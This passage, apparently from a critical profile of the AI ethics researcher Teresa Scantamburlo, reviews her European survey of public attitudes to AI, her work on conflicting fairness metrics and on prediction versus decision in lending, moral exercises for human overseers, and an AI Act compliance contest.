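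Of the respondents, 49.5% reported little or no knowledge of AI, while 20.9% rated their knowledge as advanced or expert. Nevertheless, 63.4% approved of AI. Approval was close to 80% in Romania and Spain and below 50% in France. It also varied by use, from about 67% for law enforcement and the environment to 47.3% for human resources. In two more detailed scenarios, 44.7% felt comfortable with software that scored CVs and chose who got an interview, compared with 58.3% for a smart meter that advised them on saving energy. The support for AI in law enforcement is striking after the experience with HART, but the question named only the sector, so respondents may not have had risk scores for suspects in mind.

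Two thirds of respondents had heard of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only 28.3% had heard of the Trustworthy AI guidelines, and 29.8% of the AI Act, the EU's proposed regulation on AI. The AI Act figure is still surprisingly high for a proposal that was six weeks old, and some people probably said yes because the name sounded familiar.

To learn what would increase trust, the researchers asked people to rate six measures:

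| Measure | Important or very important |
|---|---|
| Transparent information from AI providers | 76.5% |
| Laws by national authorities | 76.0% |
| Monitoring by independent bodies | 75.3% |
| Self-regulated code of conduct | 70.7% |
| Voluntary certification | 68.2% |
| Diverse design teams and consultation | 64.4% |

Scantamburlo and colleagues describe laws as the respondents' top priority, but the top three measures are practically tied. Respondents also did not have to choose between measures, so they could call all of them important.

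Respondents most often trusted universities and research centres to ensure a beneficial use of AI, at 67%. Tech companies, consumer associations and the EU each got between 52% and 55%. National governments got 47.7%, and social media companies came last at 35%.

The reported figures for support for national laws are inconsistent. Overall support was given as 76%, but the figures by age were 81% among people over 54, 71% among those under 35, and 68% in between, which average 73% when weighted by the size of each group. The error is probably in the age figures, because the overall figure matches the published breakdown of answers. It appears in both the 2023 preprint by Scantamburlo and colleagues and the journal version.

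The gender figures also look odd. More men than women reported little or no knowledge of AI (55% against 43%), and fewer men approved of it (59% against 68%). Surveys usually find the reverse, and the article cites an Italian study in which women were more concerned than men. The result could be real, or the two labels could have been swapped by accident.

### Are the answers contradictory?

Much of the article is about what Scantamburlo and colleagues call implicit contradictions, mainly that people approve of a technology they say they barely know. The article's summary for non-specialists describes public perception as "misguided".

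The survey can't show that ignorance explains people's approval of AI, because it measured how much they thought they knew. The closest it came to testing knowledge was a list of products that might contain AI. Only about half of respondents picked search engines, and a third picked calculators. These answers suggest some confusion, but they don't show that confusion leads to approval. Approval rose with education and was lowest among people with no digital skills. Germany and the Netherlands, where the most people reported knowing little about AI, were among the more sceptical countries. If ignorance explained the approval, one would expect the opposite pattern.

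Another supposed contradiction is that people liked the idea of using AI to protect the environment, but only 5% made social and environmental impact their first or second choice among seven ethical requirements. Scantamburlo and colleagues infer that people don't know about AI's environmental costs. That may be true, but the question was about the requirements in relation to CV screening and the smart meter. Few people would think of carbon emissions in connection with CV screening, and the smart meter is meant to save energy, so it is not surprising that privacy came first.

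They also find it contradictory that people want national laws but have little trust in national governments. These attitudes are quite compatible, because someone who distrusts both companies and ministers has a good reason to want binding rules, which courts can enforce against either. They make a stronger point when they observe that people wanted laws but had not heard of the one the EU was proposing.

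Finally, 71.4% agreed that better education about AI would increase their trust in it, and 61% were interested in a free course. The gap is small, and 61% is high for a course that takes up people's free time. Among those who reported little knowledge of AI, only about half were interested. This is more concerning because they might benefit most, and it supports the warning that free online courses could leave out workers with little schooling.

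Respondents in Romania, Spain, Italy and Poland were more positive about AI than those in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that the more positive countries are poorer and, according to other data, have weaker digital skills. They suggest that people there may see AI as an equalizing force. But in their own sample, Spaniards and Italians rated their digital skills highest, and the French and Germans were among those who felt least competent. A likely reason is that the survey used an online panel. In countries where many people lack basic digital skills, those who fill in web surveys are not typical of the population and are perhaps keener on technology, which could account for some of the difference between countries.

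Some 40% of respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% of Europeans who have any tertiary education, a broader category. Approval rises with education, so the 63.4% approval figure is probably too high. The preprint called the respondents a random sample, while the journal version more accurately calls them a quota sample. Quotas make a panel resemble the population in age and gender but can't correct for unmeasured traits. Each country also counts equally in the total, so Romania has the same weight as Germany, which has over four times as many people.

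Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of the sample and of self-reported knowledge. They argue that perceived knowledge still matters because it affects what people do, such as whether they sign up for a course. That is a fair reason to ask people to rate their own knowledge, but it does not justify calling the public misguided.

The word "trust" is also a problem. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, to check whether the questionnaire measured awareness, attitude and trust separately. It did, but only three questions remained in the trust group, on the EU, consumer associations and social media companies. The trust score therefore measures confidence in institutions, and someone with a high score could still refuse to let an algorithm read their CV.

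The recommendations include training journalists to cover AI, publishing reliable information in national languages, and holding local events for people who are far from the debate. Scantamburlo and colleagues also want more humanities in computer science degrees, and a check on whether the EU's existing forums for public participation work. Their best argument is that the GDPR, which came with a large information campaign and a two-year adoption period, was the only one of the three EU initiatives that most respondents knew. The other proposals are sensible, but the survey did not test them. It did show that answers can shift easily, as the share of respondents who said that AI affected their daily lives rose from 53.4% at the start to 62.2% when the question was repeated at the end. If 20 minutes of questions can do that, a campaign might change opinions too, but those opinions may not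 be very settled.

### Democracies, ChatGPT and later surveys

Long Pham of University College Cork, one of the PAICE team, used the same survey answers to study whether opinions depend on the quality of a country's democracy. *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (Pham, O'Sullivan and Mai, 2023) uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to class Italy, Poland and Romania as "flawed" democracies and the other five surveyed countries as "full" ones. On a five-point scale, the flawed democracies had a higher average attitude to AI than the full ones (3.85 against 3.54) and more trust in government bodies (3.82 against 3.64). Awareness of AI did not differ significantly. The abstract reports no difference in trust in measures to make AI safe, but the paper's table shows a small, statistically significant one (4.02 against 3.91).

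Scantamburlo joined Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues for the journal article *European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (2025), which returns to the question with 4,004 of the respondents. The 2023 paper suggests that citizens of full democracies are more sceptical of their governments, and so of AI in government. The idea is interesting, but eight countries are too few to test it. Italy, Poland and Romania, all flawed democracies in this grouping, are also poorer than most of the others, and Spain, a full democracy, approved of AI about as much as Romania did. The 2023 paper took its labels from the 2022 index, but the 2021 edition, which covers the year of the survey, classed France and Spain as flawed democracies.

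All of these answers date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The PAICE article uses ChatGPT as an example of poorly informed enthusiasm, although no respondent could have tried it. In 2021 only 26.5% said they were often or always aware when they were using a product with AI in it. By the end of 2025, according to CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*, about 80% of people in nine countries knew of ChatGPT and 63% had tried it. In a survey of several European countries, apparently from late 2025, YouGov found that 8% to 12% of people in each country used AI daily and 27% to 43% used it weekly.

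The newer surveys used different questions, so we can't use them to judge whether approval has risen or fallen since 2021. Some of the results look similar to those from 2021. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a pollster's summary of two EU-wide surveys, describes opinion as divided, and CEDMO still found the most scepticism in France and Germany. A panel study presented by CESSDA, a network of social science data archives, found that awareness of AI was widespread but confidence and practical use were limited. In 2021, the Dutch were among the sceptics, and 63% of them reported little or no knowledge of AI. In YouGov's survey, however, they were the most likely to use it, with 64% doing so in their private lives.

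## Fairness, human oversight and the move to Trieste, 2021 to 2026

In *Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning*, Scantamburlo (2021) argues that measurement alone can't settle whether a system is fair. On this view, results by group would have helped to show whether HART, Durham's custody tool, treated people fairly, but they wouldn't have been enough. She returns to Laudan's distinction between empirical and conceptual problems, and criticizes machine learning researchers for treating fairness as a purely empirical problem, like a shortage of data. She questions their beliefs that a formula can define fairness, that optimization can find the right balance between fairness and other goals, and that a technical remedy can fix the problem permanently.

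### Metrics that conflict

*Demographic parity*, which Scantamburlo calls statistical parity, requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. *Calibration*, as she uses the word, requires equal precision, so the same share of the people flagged as future offenders should reoffend in each group. The word more often describes risk scores, where it means, for example, that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to reoffend. *Equalized odds* requires equal error rates, so the classifier should catch the same share of reoffenders in each group and wrongly flag the same share of people who don't reoffend.

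An invented example shows how these definitions conflict. Two groups have 100 people each, of whom 50 and 20 reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall (share of reoffenders flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

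The classifier is calibrated, but among people who would never reoffend, it flags those in group A at four times the rate of those in group B. It also fails demographic parity, since it flags half of one group and a fifth of the other.

Better programming can't remove the conflict. If b is the share of a group who reoffend, then

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × b/(1 − b)

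If precision and recall are the same for both groups, only the last factor differs, at 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B. The false positive rates can therefore be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the classifier never raises a false alarm. Flagging more people in group B could raise its false positive rate to group A's 20%, but the group would then have 16 false alarms and 16 correct ones, so its precision would fall to 50%.

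This conflict was behind the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Other researchers replied that the tool satisfied calibration, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

### What the numbers leave out

A formal definition of fairness captures only part of the idea. Most fairness metrics are about who gets a job, a loan or bail, so they miss other harms, such as search results that display racist or sexist prejudice. They also only compare groups. Scantamburlo contrasts this with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's non-comparative idea of discrimination, in which justice means treating each person as they are entitled to be treated. A tool that wrongly labelled 40% of harmless people in every group as dangerous could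 have equal error rates across groups and still treat all the mislabelled people unjustly. But a non-comparative standard requires stated criteria for the decision, which a learned model seldom provides.

Optimization doesn't determine which trade-off to accept either. Scantamburlo cites a simulation of American bail decisions in which an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without changing the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime. A program can calculate both options, but choosing between them requires a view on what punishment is for and what prison does to people. She thinks decision-makers need practical wisdom for this, including equity in Aristotle's sense, the ability to adapt a rule when applying it mechanically would be unjust. One of her examples is a man who takes his neighbour's hose without permission to fight a fire in his own house.

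This is the least convincing part of the paper. Equity helps a judge with an unusual case, but someone who sets a cutoff for thousands of suspects has to make a rule. Officials who depart from a rule whenever it seems unjust to them may also treat similar people differently. Scantamburlo says that the choice between less crime and fewer prisoners doesn't fit an optimization problem. But every cutoff implies a trade-off between the two, whether or not anyone has discussed it, and HART's developers at least stated theirs.

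She argues more convincingly that fairness has no permanent fix. It depends on other safeguards, such as transparency, because people who don't know that an algorithm has scored them can't ask for a human to review the result. She compares fairness to what Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called a *wicked problem*, which can't be fully formulated and which the solver can never be sure of having solved. She concludes that trying to listen to minorities and other affected people matters even more than the outcome. That goes too far, since a defendant kept in jail because of a biased tool gains little from a good consultation, and without some measure of results nobody could tell whether the process was working.

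Scantamburlo considers metrics essential for dealing with discrimination in data and algorithms. Research on them undermined the idea that algorithms are objective and made the trade-offs visible. Without precise definitions, the two sides in the COMPAS dispute might still be accusing each other of miscalculating.

### Predictions and decisions

People who agree on a fairness metric still have to decide what to apply it to. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023; journal version 2024), Scantamburlo and the Zurich researchers Joachim Baumann and Christoph Heitz object to the phrase "fair prediction". They argue that a prediction affects no one until somebody acts on it, and that people can act on the same prediction in different ways.

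Their main example is a bank that earns α when a customer repays a loan, loses β when the customer defaults, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank should lend when pα − (1 − p)β > γ, which is the same as

p > (β + γ)/(α + β)

If α is €10, β is €50 and γ is €4, the bank should lend only to applicants whose chance of repaying is above 54/60, or 90%. If it raises its charges so that α is €22, and applicants' chances of repaying stay the same, the cutoff falls to 54/72, or 75%. The model is the same, but applicants between 75% and 90% now get loans. If one group has a larger share of its members in that range than another, the gap between their acceptance rates changes. Whether a system is fair by a given metric can therefore depend on the cutoff.

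The example also shows why a bank needs the probability of repayment, not just a yes or no prediction. A typical classifier predicts repayment whenever the probability is above 50%, and a bank that followed it would lose money on many of its loans.

Scantamburlo and colleagues divide the work between a *prediction-modeler*, who builds the model, and a *decision-maker*, who uses it. These are often different departments or companies. The decision-maker chooses which groups to protect, which metric to use and how much profit to give up for it, and is ultimately responsible for whether the decisions are fair. The modeler is responsible for supplying a sound prediction and the information needed to use it fairly. At a minimum, they owe each other the following:

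| | From the decision-maker | From the prediction-modeler |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | What to predict | The model, its performance, and a way to convert its scores into probabilities |
| With a fairness requirement | What to predict and which groups to compare | The model, its performance, a conversion for each group, and the spread of probabilities in each group |

The decision-maker can then look for the most profitable rule that satisfies the metric. For demographic parity and several other metrics, that rule uses a separate cutoff for each group. Two applicants with the same chance of repaying can therefore get different decisions because of their group, which many people would also call unfair.

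Baumann and Heitz had helped to prove that equal precision can lead a lender to turn away the safest applicants in a group. This happens when the required precision is lower than the share of the group who would repay, because the best rule is then to lend to people below a cutoff. The result supports the 2021 paper's warning that a system can satisfy a metric without being fair.

Separating prediction from decision is useful, but the claim that a model can't be unfair in itself is too strong. A model trained on few people from some group may barely distinguish that group's reliable members from the others, and changing the cutoff can't restore the missing information. A risk label may also affect how an officer treats a suspect before anyone makes a formal decision. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention the philosophical view that a belief can itself wrong someone, but set it aside. The division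 of roles might let the developer blame the bank and the bank blame the model. The list of what each owes the other makes shifting blame harder, if somebody checks it.

Other researchers have reached a related view. Jessica (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, introduces a working paper she wrote with Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and many others. The paper treats a deployed prediction system as a policy intervention, because the system changes how decision-makers operate. If that is right, the best way to test such a system is to measure what happens to people after an institution adopts it, which is much harder than measuring an error rate.

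### Exercises for overseers

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must understand the system's limits, know that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and be able to override the output. In 2023 Scantamburlo published two proposals about the moral side of this oversight with Giovanni Grandi, a philosopher at the University of Trieste.

In the shorter one, *A 'Little Ethics' for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Scantamburlo and Grandi borrow three levels of ethical thinking from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur: the aim of an action, the general rules it must respect, and the judgement needed in a particular case. They imagine an ethics committee reviewing an algorithm for grading students, like the one the UK introduced in 2020 during the pandemic. The committee would ask what grading is for and whether the algorithm serves that purpose. It would also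 ask whether the algorithm is fair and transparent, and whether automatic grading offends students' dignity by taking assessment out of their relationship with a teacher. Finally, it would consider the circumstances, since the algorithm might be acceptable in an emergency but not where there are too few students to assess.

These are good questions, but the paper gives no guidance on what the committee should do if its answers conflict, and it reports no trial with a real committee.

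Scantamburlo wrote *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making* with Grandi and Silvia Crafa, a computer scientist at the University of Padua. It turns the same levels into group activities. In the first exercise, team members reflect privately and then agree on their values. In the next, they decide a specific case and ask whether they could make their decision a universal rule. They then test the rule on a difficult case, and may depart from it only if their agreed values justify it.

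In the main example, an AI system gives a patient a 90% chance of an unfavourable diagnosis. The team starts with the rule "tell the truth" and might refine it to say that doctors should reveal the AI's role only if they fully agree with its assessment. It then considers a fragile patient, who might recover better without hearing every detail. The refined rule is worrying because a patient has most reason to know about the AI when the doctor disagrees with it. Scantamburlo and colleagues accept that groups may reach different conclusions from the same case, since they want to train judgement rather than produce correct rules, but a group then needs some other way to notice that it has reasoned badly.

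In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) also say that the exercises train moral dispositions and are not meant to overcome the cognitive limits of overseers. Yet much of the evidence against human oversight concerns those limits. They report that some studies found that people rely too much on automated systems and so make errors or miss problems. Others found that people reject algorithms that are more accurate than human forecasters, and that they struggle to judge how well an algorithm performs. Durham's officers, whose forecasts were slightly less accurate than HART's, would have had trouble catching its mistakes even if they were conscientious.

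### Three small trials

Crafa and Scantamburlo tried out the exercises between June and December 2024 with 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany, and 15 students at a German university. Each group considered an AI tool and recommended ways to reduce its risks. The company's employees discussed a real assistant that answered staff questions from internal documents and that 11 managers were already testing. The other two groups discussed AI tutors.

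Participants wrote down their thoughts and chose one recommendation. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their choices aloud, without comment, while the others took notes by hand. Each person also picked someone else's recommendation. In Milan, where the session lasted four hours, small groups then discussed and ranked the recommendations. The other sessions lasted 90 minutes and left out this step.

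On a five-point scale, the employees gave the session an average of 4.8 for how comfortable they felt and 4.2 for how far it stimulated ethical reflection. They agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant, and the company used a report on the session to develop the assistant further.

The trials show that people will take part in the exercise and can produce usable advice. They don't show that it improves oversight, because none of the groups had to supervise an AI system or catch its errors. The trials had no control group, and only the Milan group filled in a questionnaire, at the end of a session the researchers had moderated themselves. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge they had no good way to measure the effect on participants. They still credit the final step with helping the second and third groups see where they agreed, although those groups skipped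 it. A better test would give trained and untrained overseers the same set of AI outputs, some of them wrong, and count how many errors each group caught.

In the group discussions, reading aloud gave everyone a turn, although some employees were uneasy about speaking in front of their superiors. One student working alone would have put sustainability first, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. At the workshop, some participants worried that minority views would disappear this way. The ranking step should protect unusual ideas, but only the Milan group tried it.

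### A contest in legal compliance

Before the trials, in July 2023, Scantamburlo took part in a University of St. Gallen competition in which 12 teams judged whether four real AI applications complied with the AI Act, which was still a draft. In *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*, Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024) describe the experience of their team, Synergy4AI, which included computer scientists, lawyers and ethics experts.

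The companies ranged from start-ups to established businesses, in sectors such as telecommunications and transport. Each gave a 30-minute presentation, and the teams then had about 15 minutes to ask questions. Each team wrote a report of up to 13 pages on all four applications for a jury of legal experts, who awarded the winners €100,000. Synergy4AI had prepared for six months and tested its method on a system from a professional services firm. Its paper doesn't give the team's placing.

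The team first summarized each system on a card and assigned it to one of the law's risk levels. The example in the paper is a delivery robot, which counts as high-risk because of its link to EU machinery law. It could injure pedestrians, especially those with reduced mobility, so one sample recommendation is to test pedestrian detection with such people in mind. For high-risk systems, the team scored seven areas, including data governance and human oversight, from 1 ("not initiated") to 5 ("completed"). (The paper says six areas but lists seven.)

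These scores measure how far a company has got with its compliance work, not whether that work succeeds, so a company could score 5 for risk management and still have a dangerous robot. The team had little time and only brief documents from some of the companies, so it could hardly have tested the products.

Scantamburlo and colleagues found that the draft gave companies too much freedom to decide how risky their own systems were. Its approach was also poorly suited to general-purpose AI, because nobody can assess in advance the risks of a system with countless possible uses. The law required systems to be understandable, but practitioners had no clear idea what counted as an explanation. Lawyers and engineers struggled to communicate, and small companies might not be able to afford both.

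Their main advice was to add the AI Act's requirements to existing data protection procedures, which already require risk assessments, records and staff training. They also wanted companies to record who made each important design decision. They were optimistic that experts could make compliance work, but one short contest on a draft law is weak evidence for that.

Scantamburlo kept working on tools for such assessments. The University of Trieste lists a 2025 paper by Chiara Gallese, Scantamburlo and three colleagues on FanFAIR, a tool that partly automates the assessment of fairness in sensitive data sets. It follows a 2023 paper, written by four of the same five people, that used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree. The list also includes a 2025 paper, led by Paolo Falcarin, on using language processing to check compliance with legal requirements.

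### From Venice to Trieste

Scantamburlo was an assistant professor at Ca' Foscari by January 2024, according to her summary of the loan paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Scantamburlo, 2024). She later joined a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of these models can comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Hundreds of people took part in the drafting, so her membership is weak evidence of her influence on the text.

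In February 2025 she won the competition for the Generali Chair, which was due to start in the 2025/26 academic year. According to Generali's *To mark the 100th anniversary of the University* (2025), the insurer will fund a research post and then a full-time professorship in computer science, for 15 years in all. The University of Trieste lists her as a fixed-term researcher, not yet a professor, in its Department of Mathematics, Informatics and Geosciences. Ca' Foscari still listed her as an adjunct in March 2026.

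The long-term funding gives her unusual security for work on AI ethics, but it comes from the insurance industry, which her papers discuss. Insurers use predictions to make decisions about people, and "low risk insurance applicants" is one of the examples in the 2021 fairness paper. Generali also expects the chair to help design courses with its corporate academy. Nothing suggests that the company has influenced her research, but a study of fairness in insurance would be a good test of her independence.

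Her recent work concerns systems that institutions use or are about to adopt. She has spoken at public events such as Trieste Next, but she does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risks from more advanced AI.
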